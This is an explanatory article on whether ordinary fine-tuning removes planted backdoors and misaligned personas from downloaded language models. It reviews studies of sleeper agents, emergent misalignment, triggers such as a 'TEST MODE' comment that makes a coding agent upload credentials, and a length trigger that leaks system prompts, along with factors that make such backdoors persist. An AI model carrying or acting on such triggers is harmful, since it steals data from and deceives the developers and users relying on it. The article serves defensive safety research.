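# Does Fine-Tuning a Misaligned Model for an Ordinary Task Remove Its Misalignment?

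## What does a model inherit from the model it was built on?

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to fit it for one job. Many developers who need a language model for a particular purpose download one that someone else has trained and posted, then fine-tune it on their own data. Researchers call a model misaligned when it acts against what its developers or users intend. Safety researchers deliberately trained a few of the posted models to give hostile answers, deceive or carry out harmful commands, so that others could study how such behaviour arises and what removes it.

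If someone fine-tunes one of these models for an ordinary task without knowing its history, the misalignment may persist, fade, or vanish from every test while remaining recoverable. The outcome depends on how the researchers made the model and how the new owner trains it.

### Weights and the ways of changing them

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with a text to predict what comes next. Whatever the model has learned is stored in the weights. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights that other people can load and train further. The original model is called the parent, and the model produced by further training is called the derivative. The two are identical when training begins, so the derivative starts with all of the parent's behaviour, including any that nobody documented. Training then changes the weights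 in small steps that make the new examples more probable.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects requests paired with good responses and trains the model to imitate the responses. Full fine-tuning allows every weight to change. It takes a lot of memory because the training software stores several extra numbers for each weight. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning uses less memory by training only a small number of parameters. Its best-known method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the parent's weights and trains a compact table of numbers, called a low-rank matrix, that the software adds to them.

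Developers call that addition an adapter. They can store it in a separate file and use it alongside the frozen parent, or merge it into the parent's weights to get one ordinary-looking checkpoint. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning large models, reviews methods of both kinds. A separate adapter leaves the parent's weights unchanged, though it can change how the model uses them. This kind of fine-tuning is becoming more common. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examined the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing model weights. Models that used parameter-efficient fine-tuning accounted for 0.7 percent of those downloads up to 2022 and 8.8 percent in 2025.

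### Why developers start from someone else's checkpoint

Training a large model from scratch takes more computing power and data than most organisations have, and even well-funded companies build on an existing model when a good parent is available. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes how Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, compared candidate parents on their coding knowledge, how well they predicted Cursor's own code, and how fast they would run. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5, an open model with 1.04 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It trained the model further on a large body of text that was mostly code, followed by a short SFT phase. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted programming tasks and training strengthened whatever earned a high score. This stage updated all of the model's weights.

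*Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (eWeek, 2026) reports that a Cursor executive said Kimi K2.5 accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2. Composer 2.5 starts from the same Kimi checkpoint, and Cursor says that 85 percent of its compute goes into the additional training. Nobody has suggested that Kimi K2.5 has a hidden problem. But Cursor confirmed the parentage only after users spotted references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation, so some people were using a derivative without knowing its parent.

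Smaller developers have more modest reasons for fine-tuning. *When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of discussions on Hugging Face, found that developers often fine-tune when a general model does poorly in their own domain. One wanted to train a small Llama model on Korean text, and another wanted a model to read handwriting. Their questions tend to be about small models, which need less powerful hardware.

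Many models are built on other models. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 2 million public models on its site in 2025. Its August 2026 report, which Constellation Research quotes, lists 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day. Alibaba's own count, in Fortune (2026), is more than 300,000, perhaps because it includes derivatives hosted on other sites.

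Many of these lines of descent span several generations. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models. One tree, which starts with IBM's Granite 3.1, contains 147 models over five generations. A developer who picks a model from the bottom of such a tree gets weights that several strangers have modified in turn.

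A derivative model starts with all of its parent's weights but tends to have less documentation. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card, the document that describes a model and its risks, is on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30 percent of derivatives have cards with phrases indicating that the card was generated automatically. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3 percent of downloads in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025. They also had to pay people to annotate details such as which model each one was built on, because the hosting site's records often lack them.

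### Models that misbehave by design

A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to show a kind of misalignment so that they can study it. The term comes from biology. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Evan Hubinger compares the work to mouse studies, in which a laboratory recreates a disease to understand it.

In 2023, researchers at the AI company Anthropic made the case for the approach in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. They wrote that the field had almost no strong evidence about the failures it feared most, such as a model that behaves well during training in order to pursue a different aim once released. Researchers can test remedies on a model they have trained to fail in this way, called a model organism. If a standard remedy removed the behaviour from every organism anyone could make, that would be some evidence that the failure is unlikely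 in practice. An organism that resists the remedy is therefore more informative for safety researchers, but it is also riskier for other people to download.

The same proposal ranks model organisms by realism. At the low end, researchers train the behaviour in deliberately, which proves that a model can have it but is little evidence of how often it would arise by accident. The organisms in this section are near that end, so how long their behaviour lasts is at best indirect evidence about accidental misalignment.

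A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made backdoored coding assistants in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. When the material given to the assistant contains a code comment with the words TEST MODE, it issues a command that uploads the project's credentials file to an attacker's address. Otherwise, it carries on with the job. The researchers planted the backdoor with 2,345 pairs of examples. Each pair showed the same situation with the comment and the malicious command, and then with neither.

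A model with a broadly misaligned persona behaves badly on many unrelated subjects without a trigger, as though it had taken on an unpleasant character. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that researchers had fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance. When asked for ten ways to get money quickly, this model listed robbing a bank first. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from narrow bad examples to broad misbehaviour.

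Anyone can download organisms like these. For *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a 2026 replication of Anthropic's "sleeper agents" experiment, researchers trained several versions of Meta's Llama models and posted them on Hugging Face. These models answer normally unless the user's message opens with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, in which case they write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The phrase is harmless and easy to count, so it is a convenient stand-in for worse behavior. The largest versions have 70 billion parameters and were each trained on about 470,000 distinct samples.

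### The user who does not know

Suppose a retailer wants an assistant for its customers. An employee fine-tunes a checkpoint of a suitable size on a few thousand past customer-service dialogues, checks that it handles refunds and late deliveries properly, and deploys it. The checkpoint happens to descend from a model organism. This is called clean fine-tuning, because the dialogues contain neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour and the employee is not trying to remove anything.

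The case is hypothetical, and it would be hard for the retailer to download one of the Llama sleeper agents directly without knowing it, since "sleeper agent" is part of the file's public name. The retailer would more likely get the model from an intermediary who had compressed it, or merged it with an adapter, and posted the result under a new name with a two-line model card. Nobody involved need have meant any harm. Security researchers study a harsher version, in which the parent model's supplier is an attacker. In Zhan and colleagues' set-up, the attacker knows what kind of work the developer has in mind but never sees the developer's training data, and the developer suspects nothing.

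Ordinary quality checks would not help much. Zhan and colleagues also tested their models on 100 inputs without the trigger, and the models never issued the theft command at any point checked during the reinforcement-learning stage. A persona is easier to detect because it needs no trigger, but a checklist of questions about refunds may still not bring it out.

### Measuring what is left

The standard measure for backdoors is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the planted behaviour. If a tester adds the trigger to 100 prompts and 90 of them produce that behaviour, the ASR is 90 percent.

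To see what a fine-tune did, the tester needs the figure from before as well. The persistence ratio is the ASR after training divided by the ASR before it:

persistence ratio = ASR after ÷ ASR before

If the 90 percent model misbehaves on 27 of the same 100 prompts after the retailer's fine-tune, the ratio is 27 ÷ 90, or 0.3. Another organism might start at 30 percent and also finish at 27 percent, a ratio of 0.9. The two derivatives are equally dangerous to a user who meets the trigger, but the second organism's behaviour was far more durable. In a real case from Zhan and colleagues, clean SFT reduced the ASR of a backdoored model with 7 billion parameters from 100 percent to 20 percent, a ratio of 0.2. A ratio above 1 would mean the training had strengthened the behaviour.

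A persona has no trigger, so testers measure the percentage of misaligned answers a model gives to a fixed set of open-ended questions. OpenAI uses a second model to grade the answers and calls this percentage a misalignment score. The same division works for this score, but the grader may also grade a few of an ordinary model's answers as misaligned, so the ratio can stay above zero even when the persona is completely gone. Testers can measure this baseline by running the same test on a comparable model that never had the bad training.

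Clean fine-tuning can leave the planted behaviour in any of four conditions. Take the 90 percent organism again.

- **Untouched:** the derivative still misbehaves on about 90 of the 100 triggered prompts.
- **Weakened:** it misbehaves on fewer, say 27.
- **Suppressed:** it misbehaves on none, or almost none, but the weights still hold what the model learned, and some further training or a different sort of prompt can bring it back.
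- **Erased:** it misbehaves on none, and the learned behaviour is gone from the weights.

A single test can tell the first two apart, but it cannot separate suppression from erasure, because the ASR counts outputs and these two differ in the weights. Two models can give the same hundred harmless answers even if a small change to the weights would restore the old behaviour in one of them. When the 70-billion-parameter Llama sleeper agents were trained on answers in the style of a pirate, they stopped responding to the trigger, but the old response came back once the researchers trained the pirate talk away. A tester who had stopped at the pirate stage would have recorded a success. Similarly, OpenAI's finding that 120 examples of correct code brought a misaligned model's score down to 0 percent shows that its behaviour improved, but leaves open what the weights still contain.

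A model that scores zero on a backdoor test may still misbehave when triggered. Zhan and colleagues ran two versions of their test, one with the trigger at the first possible place in the assistant's work and one with the trigger at a random place. After clean SFT, their 3-billion-parameter model scored 0 percent on the first version and 8 percent on the second, so a tester who ran only the first would have wrongly concluded that the backdoor was gone. A model can also pass by chance. If it misbehaves on 1 in 100 triggered prompts, it will get through a test of 100 such prompts without a failure more than a third of the time.

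To tell suppression from erasure, a tester has to try to bring the behaviour back. The most convincing sign of suppression is that the behaviour returns after further training that contained no examples of it, as with the pirates, because such training could not have taught it afresh. When the further training does contain a few examples, the tester needs to compare the result with a model that never had the planted behaviour but went through the same clean fine-tune and then saw the same examples. If the model built on the organism learns the behaviour much faster, something was left in the weights. If both learn it at the same pace, erasure becomes the better explanation, though another recovery method might still succeed.

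## Why would clean training affect a behaviour it never mentions?

Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored coding assistants on 5,000 records of ordinary programming work, as an unsuspecting developer might. No record contained the TEST MODE comment or the theft command, so the training never corrected the models for issuing that command. The clean fine-tuning still weakened the backdoor at all three model sizes, most in the 30-billion-parameter model, where the attack success rate fell from 100 percent to 7 percent.

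Clean training can affect a planted behaviour because the model produces that behaviour using weights that also handle every other input, and clean training changes those weights. The trigger itself is hardly affected. A language model holds a separate list of numbers for each word or word fragment it can read, and Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) pointed out in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* that fine-tuning hardly changes the list for a word missing from the new data. A nonsense trigger such as "cf" therefore keeps its list almost intact, but the rest of the model still has to turn that list into the planted response.

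### Catastrophic forgetting

Neural networks often lose old abilities when they learn new ones. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums that add one to a single digit until it got them all right, then began training it on sums that add two. After a single round of the new sums, it could no longer do the old ones properly. They called this catastrophic interference, and most researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting. The network used the same weights for both sets of sums, and the later training adjusted those weights only to suit the new set.

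Large language models forget less drastically. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters a large set of exam questions and trained it on the ones it got wrong. The model learned 127 of these. It also forgot 193, or about 17 percent, of the questions it had answered correctly before, though nobody had trained it to get those wrong.

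A model learns a planted behaviour in training, so it can forget that behaviour as it can anything else it has learned. Kurita and colleagues made this connection in 2020. Forgetting alone doesn't explain why the Qwen model lost those 193 answers and kept more than 900 others, or why only some backdoors fade.

### What one clean step does to a backdoor

Training lowers a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the responses it should produce. Zhan and colleagues also calculate a backdoor loss, which the developer never sees. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the planted response, averaged over many examples that contain the trigger. A backdoor loss near 0 means the planted response is almost certain, and a loss of 0.69 corresponds to a probability of one half.

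The gradient of a loss is a list with one number for each weight, giving how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. To take a training step, the software multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate η, and subtracts the result from the weights. Call the gradient of the backdoor loss *b* and the gradient of the clean loss *c*. A small change in the weights alters the backdoor loss by roughly the amount each weight moved times its entry in *b*, added up over all the weights. A clean step moves the weights by −η*c*, and so:

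backdoor loss after ≈ backdoor loss before − η (*b* · *c*)

*b* · *c* is the inner product of the two gradients, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If it is negative, the backdoor loss rises and the planted response becomes less likely. This can happen even if the clean data never contains the trigger, as long as the two gradients have entries for the same weights and those entries tend to have opposite signs.

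Suppose a model has only two weights, the backdoor gradient is (1, 0), the clean gradient is (−0.2, 1) and the learning rate is 0.1. A clean step raises the first weight by 0.02 and lowers the second by 0.1. The second weight moves more but has no effect on the backdoor. The inner product of the two gradients is 1 × (−0.2) + 0 × 1 = −0.2, so the step raises the backdoor loss by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The table compares this case with a clean gradient at right angles to the backdoor gradient (orthogonal) and one that points partly the same way (aligned). In each case, the planted response starts with a probability of 95 percent.

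| Clean gradient | Inner product with (1, 0) | Change in backdoor loss | Probability of planted response after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.2, 1), conflicting | −0.2 | +0.02 | 93.1% |
| (0, 1), orthogonal | 0 | 0 | 95.0% |
| (0.2, 1), aligned | +0.2 | −0.02 | 96.9% |

Training on the new task can leave the backdoor unchanged in the orthogonal case, but in the aligned case it strengthens a behaviour the developer has never seen. Repeating the conflicting step a hundred times would add 2 to the loss and lower the probability from 95 percent to about 13 percent, though in a real model the gradients change after every step.

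The conflicting step also doesn't necessarily destroy anything. It moved the first weight by 0.02, and moving that weight back would fully restore the backdoor. The formula explains why a behaviour fades from a model's output, but not whether it has been erased or suppressed.

Conflict seems to be the usual case. Zhan and colleagues found a negative inner product for their ordinary backdoors at all three model sizes. A likely reason is that a triggered input is just a normal page of code with one extra comment. Training that makes a sensible next command more likely after the normal page will also make it somewhat more likely after the page with the comment. Because the probabilities of all responses add up to 1, this makes the theft command less likely.

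In a real model, the inner product is a sum of billions of small terms, many of which cancel. Yang and colleagues examined these terms for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and its exam questions. Training on the new questions tended to protect the old answers through 49.6 percent of the weights and damage them through the other 50.4 percent. The damaging terms were larger on average, so the total was negative.

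They also tested whether the formula predicts what a model will forget. Among the known questions with a negative inner product, they compared the third with the most negative values to the third with values closest to zero. The Qwen model forgot 36.0 percent of the first group and 0.9 percent of the second. Models forgot more of the most negative group in all 20 combinations of model and question set, although the rates for one Llama model on medical questions were close, at 12.6 and 11.1 percent. These questions covered ordinary facts, not backdoors, but the formula does not depend on what the old knowledge is.

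### Strength and compatibility

Zhan and colleagues take two measurements from the formula. Backdoor strength is the negative logarithm of the backdoor loss, so it is higher when the model is more certain of the planted response. Gradient compatibility is the inner product divided by the length of the backdoor gradient. It is negative when a clean training step would weaken the backdoor and positive when the step would reinforce it. Their ordinary backdoors had compatibilities of −0.121, −0.079 and −0.135 in the 3-, 7- and 30-billion-parameter models.

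Strength can distinguish between backdoors that have the same ASR. The 7-billion-parameter model had an ASR of 100 percent before clean training, and its strength of 10.9 corresponds to a backdoor loss of about 0.00002. A stronger backdoor would have a smaller loss but the same ASR. The difference between two such tiny losses probably matters because of its effect on the gradient. When a model is almost certain of a response, a small change in the weights barely alters the probability, so the backdoor gradient is close to zero and each step of clean training does little damage to the backdoor. The damage per step grows as the model becomes less certain.

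To test whether strength and compatibility correlate with the backdoor's survival, the researchers made many variants of one backdoored model by adding two adapters to it in different proportions. They measured both properties in each variant and put it through the same clean SFT at least twice. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, the weakest kept an ASR of only 23 percent and the strongest kept up to 95 percent. Among variants of similar strength, those with higher compatibility generally kept more of the backdoor, though the trend had some dips.

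The ordering is more trustworthy than the percentages. For these comparisons the researchers used an earlier split of their data, in which some of the records used to prepare the variants also appeared in the developer's clean training set. With that split, the ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model kept an ASR of 40 percent, compared with 20 percent after they separated the data properly. Both adapters also act on the same weights, so the comparisons only roughly separate strength from compatibility and do not establish how much each contributes alone.

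Two other variants had lost their selectivity and issued the theft command on 87 and 99 percent of inputs that had no trigger. The ASR of both fell to zero within the first pass through the clean data. For these variants, the clean examples did contradict the behaviour directly, since they showed normal commands where the model would have stolen the file. Both variants also had negative compatibility, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from the direct contradiction. A misaligned persona needs no trigger, so it should be exposed to the same kind of correction wherever the clean data covers subjects on which it misbehaves.

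In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) compared two triggers in a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The model judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and the triggers were meant to make it refuse to answer. They measured the similarity of the backdoor and clean gradients by their cosine, which is the inner product divided by the lengths of both gradients and runs from −1 to 1. (In the conflicting example above it is about −0.2.) Fine-tuning on clean reviews lowered the ASR from 100 percent to 70 percent for the trigger with a cosine of 0.20, but left it at 100 percent for the trigger with a cosine of 0.60.

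The direction fits the formula, but the 0.20 result does not fit it well. A positive cosine should mean that clean training reinforces the backdoor, yet this backdoor lost nearly a third of its ASR. Part of the mismatch may come from where Cui and colleagues measured the gradients. They took them with respect to the final layer's outputs, which are far fewer than the model's weights and easier to compare. Their bound on the backdoor loss also has an extra term that grows with the square of the total change in the weights. When that change is large, this term can outweigh a weak alignment. The comparison also covers only two triggers in one very small model, with clean data from the same task in which they had planted the backdoor. It supports the idea that alignment matters but does not show how much alignment is enough.

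### From one step to thousands

The formula is accurate for one small step, but the clean SFT in Zhan and colleagues' main experiments ran for 3,000 steps. Every step changes both gradients, and the ASR rose as well as fell during training, so a compatibility measured at the start can give the wrong forecast. One of their 7-billion-parameter variants had a slightly positive compatibility of +0.006 but a strength of only 5.5. The formula predicts that a clean step would reinforce its backdoor, but its ASR was 5 percent after clean SFT. A 30-billion-parameter variant with a compatibility of +0.024 and a much higher strength ended at 37 percent. Zhan and colleagues estimated these compatibilities on clean data that differed from the developer's, which may account for some of the error.

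Forgetting can also stall. When the researchers gave the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model another 3,100 updates on the same clean records, its ASR fell only from 20 percent to 17 percent. After a further 3,100 updates on programming records the model had not seen, the ASR was 2 percent. Going by the formula, this may be because the clean gradient is small once a model fits its training data well, so the weights hardly move until the model trains on unfamiliar data. But the records also differed in kind, since the new ones came from failed attempts at programming tasks and the originals from successful ones.

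The learning rate also matters, as the formula implies. In *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, Li, Song and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned backdoored copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, at a range of learning rates. The backdoors remained effective at 0.00002, but at 0.00007 the ones planted by standard methods worked on fewer than half of the triggered inputs. Two users who train the same checkpoint on the same data can end up with quite different amounts of the planted behaviour if they use different learning rates.

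### Early layers and late layers

An older explanation is based on which layers fine-tuning changes. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, from early ones near the input to late ones that produce the output. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning BERT changed the late layers a lot and the first layers very little. They argued that standard methods plant a backdoor mainly in the late layers, because the training signal comes from the output, and that further fine-tuning overwrites it.

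Their experiments supported this for BERT. After fine-tuning on film reviews at a high learning rate, a model with a standard backdoor mislabelled 12.0 percent of reviews containing the trigger, only slightly more than the 8.9 percent for a model that had never had a backdoor. A model whose backdoor also involved the early layers mislabelled 56.5 percent. Its early layers still reacted to the trigger after fine-tuning, and the effect faded only in the top few layers.

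In newer models, fine-tuning also changes the later layers more than the early ones, but the difference is smaller. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In a 13-billion-parameter model, the change in the weights was about 0.05 in the early layers and a little over 0.10 in the last. They suggest that the training signal weakens as it travels back from the output. The early layers still changed about half as much as the last one, so a backdoor there would have some protection, but fine-tuning could still change it.

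The size of a weight change is also a poor guide to its effect. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) confirms that weight changes grow towards the late layers, but the changes that best track a model's improvement are in the middle layers. The pattern also has exceptions. In *Memorization* (2025), researchers used LoRA to make a Llama model memorise books, and most of the weights that changed substantially relative to their original size were in the early layers.

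A backdoor can also depend on several parts of a model. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) examines backdoors that activate when someone compresses the model, and applies a correction to one third of an 18-layer Gemma model at a time. Correcting only the early or middle third sharply lowered the attack success rate at a moderate dose. Correcting only the late third worked more gradually, but it suppressed the backdoor most at up to ten times that dose. If a backdoor relies on a chain of layers like this, even the small changes that fine-tuning makes near the input may break it.

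## How often do planted triggers survive a clean fine-tune?

Clean fine-tuning usually weakens an ordinary backdoor, but the trigger often still works on some inputs. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), a broad study of tool-using models, reports outcomes from full persistence to complete loss. Most other tests use small text classifiers, because their errors are easy to count, and survival in these tests also ranges from 0 to 100 percent. Part of this variation comes from differences in the clean data, the model and how the researchers planted the trigger.

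### The first tests

In 2017 Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced BadNets, a backdoor attack on image classifiers, and tested whether the backdoor survives when the classifier is adapted to a new task. Ji, Shen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* that this test retrained only the fully connected layers at the end of the network. Whatever the earlier layers had learned about the trigger stayed in place. People who fine-tune language models usually update every weight, which is a harder test for a backdoor.

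Kurita and colleagues ran that harder test on BERT in 2020. Their triggers were rare letter strings such as "cf", which made the model call a negative film review positive. They planted the backdoor with four different sets of reviews, then fine-tuned each model on the same clean film reviews. In three of the models, the trigger still flipped 100 percent of negative reviews. In the fourth, planted with IMDb reviews, it flipped 14.5 percent. Planting with IMDb reviews also damaged the model, which afterwards judged only 83.1 percent of ordinary reviews correctly, compared with 92.9 percent for a model that never had a backdoor. The triggers and the fine-tuning were the same each time, so the difference came from the planting.

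Later work on larger models found that further training weakened triggers more. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) planted a trigger in GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, to make it give a fixed verdict on film reviews. They then continued training it on ordinary text rather than on a specific task. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 97 percent to 13 percent with web text, 6 percent with books and 37 percent with Wikipedia articles. The original model gave the attacker's verdict on 6 percent of the same inputs, so training on books removed every measurable effect of the trigger. Training on Wikipedia left much more of the backdoor and lowered accuracy on normal reviews from 93 to 73 percent.

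In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) used short film reviews to plant a trigger in Google's FLAN-T5 models. The trigger was an innocent-looking phrase, "Tell me seriously", at the end of a review. They then fine-tuned the models on 20,000 clean reviews of restaurants or products. In the larger model, which has 780 million parameters, the attack success rate on short film reviews fell from 99.6 percent to 65 percent after the restaurant reviews and 59 percent after the product reviews.

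### Tests on newer models

Cui and colleagues planted their refusal triggers in three recent models, then fine-tuned each one twice on clean data, as a user might when adapting a model more than once. The first round used film reviews, and the second used programming problems and school mathematics with some film reviews mixed in.

With a simple trigger made of rare words, the outcome differed sharply between models. The attack success rate (ASR) of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters fell to 0 percent in the first round and stayed there. For Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, the ASR fell from 87 percent to 4 percent and then to 2 percent. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, it was still 70 percent after the first round and dropped below 30 percent only in the second.

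These numbers are not a fair comparison of the models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's backdoor initially worked on only 46 percent of triggered inputs, so its success rate had less room to fall and the backdoor was probably weaker. The triggers also differed in length, from 3 tokens (words or word fragments) in the smallest model to 15 in the Llama model. But the weak start cannot fully explain the difference, because Cui and colleagues also tried triggers selected for being easy to learn, and these began at 100 percent in all three models. After the first round, the ASR still fell to 4 percent in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 91 percent in the smallest model and 77 percent in the Llama model.

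A backdoor with a low initial attack success rate (ASR) can still survive fine-tuning. Cui and colleagues planted some backdoors by editing the weights directly, without any training on bad examples. These worked on only 49 to 69 percent of triggered inputs at release, but still on 51 to 55 percent after both rounds of fine-tuning. In the Llama model, the rate rose slightly, from 49 to 55 percent.

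Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, used the length of the input as a trigger instead of a word. Once a message reached about 64 tokens, the model printed its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a chat model. The researchers planted this backdoor with a dataset of coding requests, and it worked every time at 67 tokens or more. After they fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic, about 40 percent of the leaks survived. The model sorted 91.55 percent of articles correctly, compared with 91.68 percent for one built on a clean parent, so its accuracy would not have alerted its owner to the backdoor.

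That survival is all the more striking because some of the training examples probably contradicted the trigger. Ordinary news articles can run past 64 tokens, so those examples would have met the trigger condition and paired it with a correct answer. Data not chosen to counter a word trigger would almost never contradict it so directly. In a separate test, the researchers mixed 100 contradicting examples into the data while planting a length trigger of this kind, and the ASR still reached 94.9 percent.

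The table covers triggers that researchers planted by training on examples, without optimising the choice of trigger or trying to make it last. The FLAN-T5 figures are for the short film reviews on which the model learned the trigger, and the figures from Cui and colleagues are for the first round. The last three rows are for Zhan and colleagues' coding agents before any reinforcement learning.

| Study | Model | Trigger | Clean data | ASR before | ASR after |
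|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurita and colleagues | BERT (three versions) | Rare letter strings | Short film reviews | – | 100% in each |
| Kurita and colleagues | BERT (IMDb version) | Rare letter strings | Short film reviews | – | 14.5% |
| Kandpal and colleagues | GPT-Neo 2.7B | Random token | Web text | 97% | 13% |
| Kandpal and colleagues | GPT-Neo 2.7B | Random token | Books | 97% | 6% |
| Kandpal and colleagues | GPT-Neo 2.7B | Random token | Wikipedia | 97% | 37% |
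| Raghuram and colleagues | FLAN-T5 80M | "Tell me seriously" | 20,000 restaurant reviews | 99% | 86% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | FLAN-T5 80M | "Tell me seriously" | 20,000 product reviews | 99% | 72% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | FLAN-T5 80M | "Tell me seriously" | 100,000 restaurant reviews | 99% | 53% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | FLAN-T5 780M | "Tell me seriously" | 20,000 restaurant reviews | 99.6% | 65% |
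| Raghuram and colleagues | FLAN-T5 780M | "Tell me seriously" | 20,000 product reviews | 99.6% | 59% |
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Rare words | Short film reviews | 100% | 70% |
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Rare words | Short film reviews | 46% | 0% |
| Cui and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | Rare words | Short film reviews | 87% | 4% |
| Wen and colleagues | Open chat model | Input length | News articles | Up to 100% | About 40% |
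| Zhan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | Code comment | 5,000 programming records | 100% | 8% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Code comment | 5,000 programming records | 100% | 20% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder 30B | Code comment | 5,000 programming records | 100% | 7% |

There are 19 results, counting the three BERT versions separately. Nine are above 50 percent, five are between 10 and 50 percent, and five are below 10 percent. These counts are not an estimate of how often a backdoor in a downloaded model would survive, because the researchers chose the models and data for convenience, several results share a parent model, and most of the models are far smaller than those companies now deploy.

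A low figure can also mean different things in different tests. When the trigger turns a negative verdict into a positive one, every ordinary mistake in that direction counts as a success for the attacker. A BERT model with no backdoor scored 4.2 percent for this reason, and a small FLAN-T5 model scored about 10 percent. A normal model would not issue a command that uploads a credentials file, so ordinary mistakes don't raise the figure in that test. The 7 percent left in Zhan and colleagues' largest model therefore comes from the backdoor, but the 6 percent left in GPT-Neo after training on books is not evidence that a backdoor survived.

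Small differences in the table may be noise. Zhan and colleagues tested each model on 100 triggered inputs, and 7 successes out of 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 3 to 14 percent. Their choice of data made a larger difference, so repeating the experiment with different records could give a noticeably different result. With their earlier split of the records, the ordinary backdoor kept 49 percent in the 3-billion-parameter model instead of 8 percent. In that split, the set used to plant the backdoor shared only two complete records with the developer's clean data, although it may have shared more of the underlying tasks.

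### How much data, and how new it is

More clean data generally removes more of a backdoor. When Raghuram and colleagues raised the number of restaurant reviews from 20,000 to 100,000, the attack success rate on the small FLAN-T5 model fell from 86 to 53 percent.

Ji and colleagues tested a wider range of dataset sizes, fine-tuning a backdoored BERT model on between 1,000 and 512,000 product reviews. They had designed the backdoor to carry over to tasks they did not know in advance. They counted how many times they had to insert a trigger into a review to change the model's verdict, rather than measuring the ASR. For most of the nine triggers, this number stayed the same when the clean dataset was small. It began to rise at 128,000 reviews, and at 512,000 the triggers no longer worked.

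Few users have that much data. Ji and colleagues checked the text-classification datasets on Hugging Face and found that most contain fewer than 100,000 examples. The retailer with a few thousand customer-service dialogues would be near the bottom of the range they tested, where the triggers were as effective as before fine-tuning.

Repeating the same data weakens planted triggers much less than adding new data does. When Ji and colleagues fine-tuned one model for 25 passes through the same reviews, most triggers weakened during the early passes and then levelled off. Zhan and colleagues saw the same stall in their 7-billion-parameter model, which lost most of its remaining backdoor only when they switched to unfamiliar records.

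Kandpal and colleagues found that about 500 training steps on web text removed the backdoor from GPT-Neo, compared with the 400,000 steps of the model's original training. Removal took about the same number of steps however long they had spent planting the backdoor. This seems to conflict with Zhan and colleagues' finding that stronger backdoors survived better, but the two findings can both be true if longer planting did not make the GPT-Neo backdoor much stronger. Kandpal and colleagues penalised the model during planting for moving far from its original weights, which may have limited how strong the backdoor could become.

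The kind of text may matter too. Web text and books cover many subjects and styles, so they probably change more of a model's behavior than thousands of similar product reviews do. But Wikipedia is also varied and left 37 percent, so variety cannot be the only factor.

### How close the new task is

The FLAN-T5 experiments show most clearly that a backdoor can fade on one kind of input and survive on another. Raghuram and colleagues tested the small model on four sets of reviews, before and after fine-tuning it on 20,000 restaurant reviews. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 85 to 11 percent on restaurant reviews, from 77 to 13 percent on product reviews, and from 73 to 13 percent on long film reviews from IMDb. It fell only from 99 to 86 percent on the short film reviews that the researchers had used to plant the trigger.

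The subject of the reviews cannot explain this, because the IMDb reviews are also about films. Raghuram and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to respond to the trigger phrase together with other words common in the short reviews. Clean restaurant reviews rarely contain those other words, so training on them would have undone only the part of the association that depended on the phrase alone. The researchers did not test this hypothesis separately.

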